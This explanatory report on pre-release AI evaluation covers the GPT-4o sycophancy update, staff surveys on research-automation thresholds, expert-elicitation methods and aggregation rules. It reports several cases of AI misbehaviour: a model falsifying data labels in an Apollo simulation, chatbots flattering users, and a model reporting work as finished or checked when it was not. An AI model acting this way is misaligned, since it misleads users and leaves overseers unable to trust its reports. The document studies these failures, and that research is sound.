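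A rate of 1 harmful conversation in 10,000 matters a great deal for a popular product. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had one conversation a week, 50,000 of those conversations would be harmful.

An A/B test is usually harder, because the old model also causes some harm and the test has to detect a difference between the two rates. Suppose the old model causes harm in 1 in 10,000 conversations and the new model causes harm twice as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 235,000 conversations in each group, again assuming that every harm is recognised.

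The same arithmetic applies to automated tests, where large samples are easier to collect. In one of Apollo's simulations, GPT-6 Astra labelled data for a research project on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. At that rate, a test with 1,000 runs would have had an 18% chance of finding no falsified labels. Apollo also did 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, and found no falsified labels. The upper bound on the falsification rate in those runs is 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. This bound applies only to that scenario and prompt, so it can't be used as a general rate of dishonesty.

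### Whether users prefer flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If users like this, a sycophantic model will do well in user trials even if its answers are worse. In a 2023 study described in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Anthropic found that preference models, which learn to predict which answers people will like, often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones.

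In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions. Both results held whether people read hypothetical chats or talked to the model themselves.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to give the most useful advice as their reason for choosing a chatbot.

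The main evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Before deciding, some participants talked to an ordinary chatbot and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

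These findings are compatible if people like some flattery but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the user was inclined to do, and for the other chatbot the gap was 59 points. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level of sycophancy users like best. The subject may also matter, since people probably want sympathy more when they discuss their lives than when they choose investments.

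Flattery does not always lead to worse decisions. The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information. A developer therefore can't assume that a popular model is harmful. But a preference score can't show whether users prefer a new model because it is more helpful or because it is more flattering, so the developer needs other evidence to find out.

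Public preference leaderboards, where visitors vote for the better of two answers, probably favour answers that agree with the voter. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites evidence that people's recorded preferences can favour such answers even when they are no more truthful. Luck can also raise a model's score. Suppose a company privately enters ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best result. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the published score will be about 15 points too high on average. A high rank is therefore some evidence that people enjoy using a model, but very little that it is safe.

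### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT in early 2025, and OpenAI updated its personality and abilities every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the April update, explains how the company trained and tested it. In the last phase of training, the model writes answers, and each gets a score based on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct and safe. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

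For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI then checked the update in four ways. It ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. In expert tests that the company called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the model and judged whether it behaved well. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered sensitive questions such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small share of users, who seemed to like the model.

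None of these checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, explicitly discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said the update was one of a handful of versions that reached A/B testing. It stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

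The expert testers were less happy. OpenAI writes that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off and some were concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. The warning sounds much clearer in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's newspaper report. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them that the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

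OpenAI had good test results but uneasy testers, and it launched the update because users had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". If OpenAI's account is right, the expert evidence was weak as well as overruled. The testers' description, "slightly off", could have meant a harmless change of style, and it gave decision-makers nothing specific to check. If a tester had written that the model praised bad plans, a colleague could have given it 50 bad plans and counted how many it praised in an afternoon.

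The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

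The previous version, from late March, was not a safe baseline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version anyway to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test compares a new model only with the old one, so if the old one is already too flattering, the new one can match it and still be harmful.

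The problem in April was common enough for users to notice it within days, so a larger trial would not have helped. The company needed to measure sycophancy itself, which it did a few months later with GPT-5 by grading a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. Sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

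After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each release;
- block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests looked good;
- give more weight to expert testing;
- sometimes add an opt-in alpha test;
- improve its automated evaluations and A/B tests;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to put more weight on users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between several default personalities.

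The company did some of what it had promised. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 included a section on sycophancy, in which the automated score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for its replacement (lower is better). In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests of emotional reliance and described work with more than 170 mental health experts. By then users could also choose a personality for ChatGPT. The 2026 system cards for ChatGPT's default models list the tests on which a new model did worse.

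OpenAI's cards from May and August 2026 have no section on sycophancy. The company may still test for it internally, but customers can no longer see the results there. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether expert testers now have more influence.

OpenAI's record on its most important promise, to block launches, is mixed. The August 2026 update to ChatGPT did significantly worse than the previous version in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of safe messages fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share of unsafe ones tripled. OpenAI released the update anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. It had used similar reasoning in May, when scores for emotional reliance fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. According to VentureBeat, it had also released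 a model in March that scored lower on self-harm and sexual content than its predecessors.

The August decision has a reasonable defence. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better on them than GPT-5.5 Instant did at launch (83.9%). OpenAI also looked for the specific harm in its user trials, which it had not done in April 2025. But serious conversations about self-harm are rare, and OpenAI reported its finding without saying how many it had examined. Without that number, readers can't work out how large an increase the trials could have missed. OpenAI had promised to act on imperfect warning signs even when A/B tests looked good, but in this case it went with the user trials.

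### What came to light about harm to users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases. The March version, which OpenAI restored, was in use for much longer.

OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures do not show that the chatbot caused the problems, and they describe the period after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o. They do suggest that the problems were common enough for a trial to find. At a rate of 0.07%, a random sample of about 4,300 users has a 95% chance of including at least one case. But in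 the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so even a very large trial would have missed such cases.

Before the April update, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, since people who are already struggling may use it more. But it was a reason to distrust the return rate as a measure of success, because a rise in daily use can't be taken as a sign that users are better off. The commercial pressure to increase use continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users and circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

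Several families have sued OpenAI. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, before the update, and died in April. His parents sued that August, and Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the case would put chatbot sycophancy before a jury. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight US states sued the company the same week. Many of the states' claims resemble the ones Meta settled in August 2026 over teenagers' use of social media.

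## Questioning a small group of experts

Before the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off, but they produced no estimate to weigh against the A/B test results. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting such estimates from experts. Developers need it most when a model has saturated their automated tests, because the judgment of people who have used the model may be the best evidence left.

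An ordinary meeting is a poor way to collect expert judgment. The most senior person often speaks first, others adjust their answers to match, and a junior colleague with a serious doubt may keep quiet.

### Choosing and preparing the experts

A good expert panel needs people who know the subject and people who know how to use the model. A virologist who has never worked with a chatbot may ask it poor questions and conclude that it is weak. When Anthropic had people probe Claude Mythos 5.1 for help with biological weapons, those who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while the others tended to carry them into their plans.

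Choosing only the heaviest users creates a different problem, because their work may be unusually easy to automate. For a survey on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 who used its coding tool most. For the next model, it added people in infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic gave this reason in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, but added that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well either.

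Ideally, the experts neither gain nor lose from the answer. An employee who owns shares in the developer has a reason to want the model released, and a consultant who hopes for another contract may not want to delay a launch. A researcher whose budget depends on models being dangerous has the opposite bias. Outsiders can't always replace staff, because often only staff have used an unreleased model for weeks. A developer can still question both groups, record everyone's interests, and have someone outside the release team collect the answers so that managers can't see who gave which answer.

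Everyone should also have enough time with the right version of the model. The Opus 4.5 participants spent more than two hours testing it on their own research tasks. The tools the model is given matter as much as the testing time. In one task, Opus 4.6 made a piece of machine-learning code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. An expert who had seen only the standard scaffold would have had little basis for predicting what the model could do after three months of improvements.

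The question should be precise and neutral, and the answer should be a number, because "unlikely" may mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. "How likely is it that the model can do this job?" is better than "Do you agree that the model can't yet do this job?", because the second reveals which answer the developer expects.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of a group without the social pressure of a meeting. It works like this:

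1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and each answers privately and gives reasons.
2. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, such as the median and the range, with the reasons but without names.
3. The experts reconsider and answer again. Those whose answers are far from the middle explain why.
4. The facilitator repeats this until the answers stop changing much.

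In an early experiment, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the last round, the highest answer was about twice the lowest.

The answers may have converged because the experts learned from each other's reasons, or because the outliers got tired of disagreeing. The final numbers look the same either way, so agreement at the end of a Delphi exercise is weak evidence that the answer is right. A facilitator can partly separate the two explanations by keeping the first answers and asking anyone who changed their answer why. An expert who moved from 2% to 8% after learning about new tools had a good reason, unlike one who moved because most people said 8%.

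Delphi is also slow, since each round of written answers can take days. Because the experts never talk directly, two people who have understood a question differently may not notice for several rounds.

### The IDEA protocol

Australian researchers developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) largely for conservation and biosecurity, where people often have to decide before they have good data. As in Delphi, experts give their estimates privately, but they can also talk to each other.

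First, the experts study the question and the evidence, then give private estimates with reasons. The facilitator shows the group these estimates without names. The experts then discuss them, questioning each other's evidence and checking that they are all answering the same question, but they don't have to agree. Afterward, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines the second estimates into one figure with a formula, usually an average.

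Suppose four experts estimate the probability that, within three months, a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. The numbers here are invented:

| Expert | First estimate | What came up in the discussion | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | A had counted a model that needs a colleague's help every day | 15% |
| B | 2% | B had never seen the model with the newest tools | 8% |
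| C | 10% | Nothing new to C | 10% |
| D | 5% | C described a week-long project that the model had finished alone | 12% |

The discussion corrected A's estimate, which was too high, and B's and D's, which were too low. If the facilitator had spoken only to A, the group's average would have fallen from 19% to 8%. With everyone in the discussion, it fell to 11%.

For quantities, the protocol uses a question in four steps:

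1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The best guess comes third because people who give it first tend to choose too narrow a range around it. The last step lets people pick a range they find natural and then say how much they trust it. Most find this easier than producing a 90% range.

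The facilitator then converts all the ranges to the same confidence level. If L is the low value, H the high, B the best guess and C the stated confidence, the 90% range runs from B − (B − L) × 90/C to B + (H − B) × 90/C. Suppose an engineer guesses that a model makes her 1.6 times as productive, with a low of 1.2, a high of 2.5 and 60% confidence. Her 90% range is 1.0 to 2.95, which, unlike her original range, includes the possibility that the model made no difference.

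The conversion is only a rough rule, and it can produce impossible values that the facilitator has to cut off. It also doesn't suit questions about whether a single event will happen, because no later observation can show that the "true" probability was 10%. For those questions, facilitators usually ask only for a low, a high and a best guess.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", which was then its threshold for AI research. Its automated tests no longer helped much. The model scored 0.61 on a set of research tasks where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out its having reached the threshold. It also achieved a speed-up of 427 times, well above the 300 times that Anthropic considered equal to 40 hours of an expert's work. The model still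 failed some tests, including one that required writing a compiler for an unusual programming language, but Anthropic wrote that its determination rested "primarily on an internal survey" of 16 technical staff.

The main question was whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. These were the first answers:

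| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not chosen "unlikely". Several had given other answers that didn't fit with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It published the result as none of 16.

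The staff also estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so the typical respondent reported getting twice as much done. A few large answers raised the mean to 152%. If all 16 people answered and only one said 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no rule in advance for how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold, although it expected that a model that had crossed it would get many. For Opus 4.5, it had decided to rule out the threshold if fewer than half the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median estimate was below a threefold boost. Even the first answers about Opus 4.6 would have met this standard, with five of 16 positive and a median estimate of a twofold boost. But the standard was too lenient, because it could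 have been met even if seven of 16 researchers thought the model could do a junior colleague's job.

The written comments may have been more useful than the count. Staff said the model lacked taste in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Some thought it had enough "raw power" for the job and had seen it finish week-long tasks in under a day with some help. A colleague can check claims like these by giving the model a large codebase and watching it work. Anthropic concluded that it was in a "gray zone" and that near-future models would probably cross the threshold.

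### METR's criticisms

Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report as the main evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that argument. METR had seen the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the review came out in May without redactions.

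METR's most important objection to the survey was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 0.1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. A panel of 16 people who all believed the chance was 1% would produce the same result, none out of 16, as a panel of 16 who all believed it was 40%. A developer that would hold a model back at a 5% chance would need to treat these panels very differently, but could not tell from the survey results which one it had. Zvi Mowshowitz had made the same point in *Claude Opus 4.6* soon after the release, arguing that Anthropic needed to rule the threshold out and had only asked whether it was unlikely.

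METR called the sample size a minor issue. If the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, the calculation for conversations with no harm found would work here too. With none of the 16 saying yes, the 95% upper bound on the share of all such staff who would say yes is 17%, or about one in six. In the first answers, five of the 16 said yes, which is 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 56%.

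Both figures describe how many staff hold an opinion, not the probability that the model had crossed the threshold. A larger sample would only measure that opinion more precisely. A thousand people could all say "unlikely" while each privately put the chance at 40%. They could also all be wrong for the same reason, since colleagues use the same tools and hear the same internal arguments.

The selective follow-up also drew criticism. Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the process could reduce the number of positive answers but never increase it. Some of the 11 who said "unlikely" may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold, but nobody asked them. METR added that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Mowshowitz wondered whether the follow-up had in effect reminded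 the five how important it was not to say yes. METR found no reason in the summaries to suspect strong pressure, and rated this issue as minor.

METR treated a related problem as more serious. One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no clear answer. METR removed this objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

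The survey's title and framing may also have influenced respondents. Anthropic called it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told respondents at the start that it would be a main input in ruling the threshold in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to mention the purpose, but found it plausible that this wording nudged people towards low answers. It rated this issue as minor.

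Some of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect version of the survey. METR's earlier experiments had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their own work. It also noted that a model need not replace researchers completely to be dangerous. AI progress could still speed up enormously if humans only chose the direction and AI systems did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment. METR's other objection was that Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research, without explicitly arguing for this.

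METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR (2026) explained that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Its agreement depended on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a key field of research. METR had this evidence in May, but most of it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model in February.

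METR made several recommendations:

- offer an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage;
- survey more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long;
- use neutral wording;
- track other signs of faster progress, such as improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and spending on research.

Asking for percentages would probably help the most, since it takes almost no effort and would have distinguished the 1% panel from the 40% panel. None of the recommendations addresses the respondents' stake in the answer. The respondents were judging their own employer's product, and a positive answer could have led to extra requirements for the company.

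### The fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, reports a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it did not talk to them. It relied mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to staff and observed their work.

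The answers were close to the first answers about Opus 4.6, although Anthropic described the new model as a striking leap. With so few respondents, the similarity could be due to chance. It could also mean that the question doesn't measure ability very well, because people may raise their standard for what a researcher does as models improve.

A separate survey caused more argument. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI, and reported a geometric mean of about 4×. (A geometric mean multiplies the n answers and takes the nth root, so a few huge answers affect it less than they affect an ordinary mean.) The system card gave neither the question nor the number of respondents. METR (2026) describes the survey as a poll of 130 people on the workplace chat service Slack. According to The Decoder, Anthropic later reported a median of 4×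 from a survey of 130 employees in March, and said the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from an AI safety nonprofit, objects that "4×" could mean several very different things:

| Meaning | What "4×" would say |
|---|---|
| Faster staff | AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast without it |
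| More staff | AI is as useful as having four times as many similar employees without it |
| Same work without AI | Last week's work would have taken four times as long |

AI can speed up someone's work much more than it increases the value of what they produce. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on experiments that AI doesn't speed up. In the other half, she uses AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken her 140 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would take 160 hours, or four times as long. But she would never have spent 140 hours on charts and dashboards. If they are worth as much to her as 30 hours of experiments, her week was worth 50 hours of unassisted work, and AI made her only 1.25 times as productive.

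METR found a gap of this kind in its survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median estimate was 3× when METR asked about speed, and between 1.4× and 2× when it asked in three ways about the value of their work. The sample was far from random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Even so, the same people gave very different answers depending on the question, so Anthropic's figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the question was worded.

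The meaning matters because Anthropic's threshold had changed by then to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research uses a simple model to relate how fast staff work to that pace. If staff work S times as fast and computing power stays the same, progress in algorithms speeds up by a factor of S^0.55. Algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of 2/3 × S^0.55 + 1/3.

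| Speed of staff | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 1.55× (Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic) | 1.2× |
| 4× | 1.75× |
| 5.3× | 2× |

On this model, a true fourfold speed-up would put Anthropic close to its threshold. Anthropic agreed that 4× fell short of a doubling, but thought a doubling would take roughly 40×, about ten times the uplift it had observed. It argued that researchers still need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Redwood Research was very sceptical of the 40× figure if "uplift" means staff working faster.

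The model's exponent is also uncertain. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, and over that range a fourfold speed-up of staff gives 1.3 to 2.1 times the usual pace of progress. A better survey would therefore settle only the part of the dispute about how much faster staff work. If it found that they were working at 1.5× speed, though, the exponent would hardly matter, because progress would be well below twice the usual pace for any exponent in that range.

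Redwood Research and METR disagree somewhat about whom to ask. METR recommends managers and people who study productivity, who may be better placed to compare employees. Redwood Research would rather survey staff who have thought carefully about the different meanings, even if they are unrepresentative, and would prefer an outside organisation to run the survey. A representative sample matters less here than in a consultation about acceptable risk, because the aim is to find the right number, not to give everyone a say.

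### Whether later surveys improved

The 18-person survey on Mythos Preview was better in one respect, because Anthropic published the answers without trying to change them. But it was still small, and the published answers depended on a 50% chance.

Anthropic's later publications give little sign of better surveys. When explaining why Claude Mythos 5 was below the AI research threshold, Anthropic reported no new survey of staff opinion. It mentioned internal measures that include productivity estimates, but kept most of them private for competitive reasons. The main evidence was again its experience of using the model every day. To illustrate this, it had Claude search a sample of 886 uses for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't.

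A list of a model's mistakes has an advantage over a survey, because outsiders can judge the examples for themselves. But it can't show how close the model is to the threshold. Human researchers make mistakes too, and Anthropic did not put a sample of their work through the same process.

Anthropic again published no new staff survey for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR, an outside organization, questioned the company's experts by sending a questionnaire and interviewing a member of the team that tracks AI research ability. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and suspected that the staff estimates for Mythos Preview had been too high. An outside interviewer has less reason to want a particular answer, but one interview can't show how much the company's researchers disagree.

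A survey that followed METR's advice need not delay a release much. On Monday, a developer could send 30 staff and ten outsiders a neutral question and give those who need it a few days of access to the model. On Thursday, each person would privately give a percentage with reasons. On Friday, they would see everyone's answers without names, discuss them for an hour, and answer again. The developer could then publish both sets of answers to show how far the discussion had moved people and in which direction.

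## Turning several estimates into one

After a panel has answered a question privately, discussed it and answered again, the developer has several probabilities. To compare them with a cutoff, it needs an aggregation rule, a formula or procedure that combines them into one. Suppose five experts put the chance that a model is over the threshold at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, and the developer will hold the model back if the combined estimate is 10% or more. In this table, p is an expert's probability, n is the number of experts, and o is the odds, p / (1 − p).

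| Rule | Calculation | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 11.6% | Hold |
| Median | The middle answer | 5.0% | Release |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest answers and average the rest | 5.7% | Release |
| Geometric mean of odds | o = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then p = o / (1 + o) | 5.7% | Release |
| Extremizing | Raise that mean to a power above 1, here o^1.5, then convert it to a probability | 1.5% | Release |
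| Performance weighting | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with larger weights for experts who did well on test questions | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |

A manager who saw the five answers before choosing the rule for combining them could reach either decision, and could give a respectable reason for the choice. The developer should therefore commit to a rule in writing before anyone answers.

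Experts who know the rule may also exploit it. Given the other four answers, an expert who wanted to stop the release could raise the mean to 10% by answering 32%. Exaggerating would not work under the median, because answers of 40% and 99% have the same effect on it.

### What each rule assumes

The mean is the right rule if one of the experts has the correct probability and the developer has no idea which. It also suits calculating expected loss, which rises in proportion to p. Its weakness is that when most experts think the event unlikely, high answers affect the mean much more than low ones. The 40% answer contributes 8 of the mean's 11.6 percentage points, while changing the lowest answer from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the mean by only 0.2 points.

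The median protects the result from a typing error or from one person who answered the wrong question. But the median would still be 5% if the two most worried experts had both said 99%. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, notes a similar effect on the forecasting site Metaculus, which publishes a median weighted towards recent forecasts. If a minority of forecasters started copying a chatbot, the published figure might hardly move. This stability helps when the minority is wrong, but it also stops a minority that is right from correcting the figure.

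The trimmed mean drops one answer from each end. With small probabilities, dropping the highest answer changes the mean much more than dropping the lowest. Leaving out only the 1% would raise the mean to 14.3%, while leaving out only the 40% would lower it to 4.5%. Trimming makes sense if the highest answer is usually a mistake.

An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that new evidence can be applied before or after combining the estimates, with the same result. If a test result doubles every expert's odds, the combined estimate becomes 10.8% either way. The arithmetic mean gives 18.2% if the experts update their answers before the developer combines them, and 20.8% if the developer updates the combined figure.

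However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to answers near zero. If the expert who said 1% had said 0.01%, the result would fall from 5.7% to 2.3%, and an answer of exactly zero would make the result zero whatever the others said. *Expert Aggregation with Dependence* (Kallen and Cooke, 2002) reports the same problem with a related method. A developer can limit the problem by setting a minimum answer in advance, such as 0.1%.

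Extremizing is meant for experts who each hold a different piece of evidence. If five people start from the same probability and each finds a separate reason to lower it, the five reasons together justify a lower figure than any one of them does alone. The average of their estimates doesn't reflect this, so extremizing moves it further in the direction the evidence points.

The usual formula assumes that everyone started at 50%. Suppose instead that they started at 2%, because few earlier models had come near the threshold. Their evidence then raised the estimate to 5.7%, and extremizing by the same factor should raise it further, to 9.4%, but the formula in the table lowers it to 1.5%. Extremizing would also count much of the evidence several times if the experts are colleagues who have read the same reports. For a release decision, it is probably better to skip this step unless the developer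 knows where the experts started and what each of them has seen.

### Weighting experts by their record

Performance weighting gives more influence to experts who have shown that they can judge how much they know. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known version, the Classical Model. Experts answer about ten test questions alongside the real ones, and the organiser knows the answers to the test questions.

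For each test question, the expert gives a value that the true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below, and four more values for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. These five values divide the possible answers into six intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, over many questions about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 20% in the next, then 25%, 25%, 20% and 5%.

Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, multiplies a statistical accuracy score by an information score to get each expert's weight. Accuracy is measured from the mismatch between the expert's stated probabilities and the true answers. This mismatch is 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), summed over the six intervals, where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in an interval and p is the share that should have. The accuracy score is the probability of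 a mismatch at least this large if the expert's probabilities were right, and a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom approximates it. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Experts who perform below a chosen cutoff get no weight, according to the review *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019).

With 20 test questions, the ideal counts in the six intervals are 1, 4, 5, 5, 4 and 1. An expert with counts of 1, 3, 6, 5, 4 and 1 gets an accuracy score of 0.99. An overconfident expert, whose ranges were too narrow, might have counts of 5, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 4 and a score of about 0.005. If both are equally informative, the first gets about 180 times the weight of the second. If the second is three times as informative, the first still gets about 60 times the weight. Cooke designed the weights this way so that nobody can make up for poor accuracy by sounding precise.

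The method can therefore make one person's answer decisive. Suppose one of the five experts gets 80% of the weight and the expert who said 10% gets the rest. The combined estimate is 6% if the favoured expert said 5%, but 34% if they said 40%.

### Whether performance weights do better

Cooke and Goossens report that the Delft database contains about 67,000 judgments by 521 experts, on subjects from nuclear power to volcanoes. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), they also compared performance weights, equal weights and the best expert alone in 45 cases. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 cases, and higher than both alternatives in 27. The difference can be large. For eight experts on how material spreads after a nuclear accident, Kallen and Cooke give an overall score of 0.44 with performance weights and 0.13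 with equal weights.

These comparisons favour the method because Cooke and Goossens scored the rules with the method's own formula and on the same test questions that had determined the weights. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports a fairer comparison on new questions, using a computer simulation with eight experts, 20 test questions and 40 new ones. Performance weights reduced the error on the new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. When the simulation also optimized the weights on the test questions, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts and most of the gain disappeared.

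Some other studies found less benefit. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams and Wilson, 2020) cites three in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. It also reports Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten test questions are far too few, since detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke accepts that ten questions reveal only large differences, but replies that these are common.

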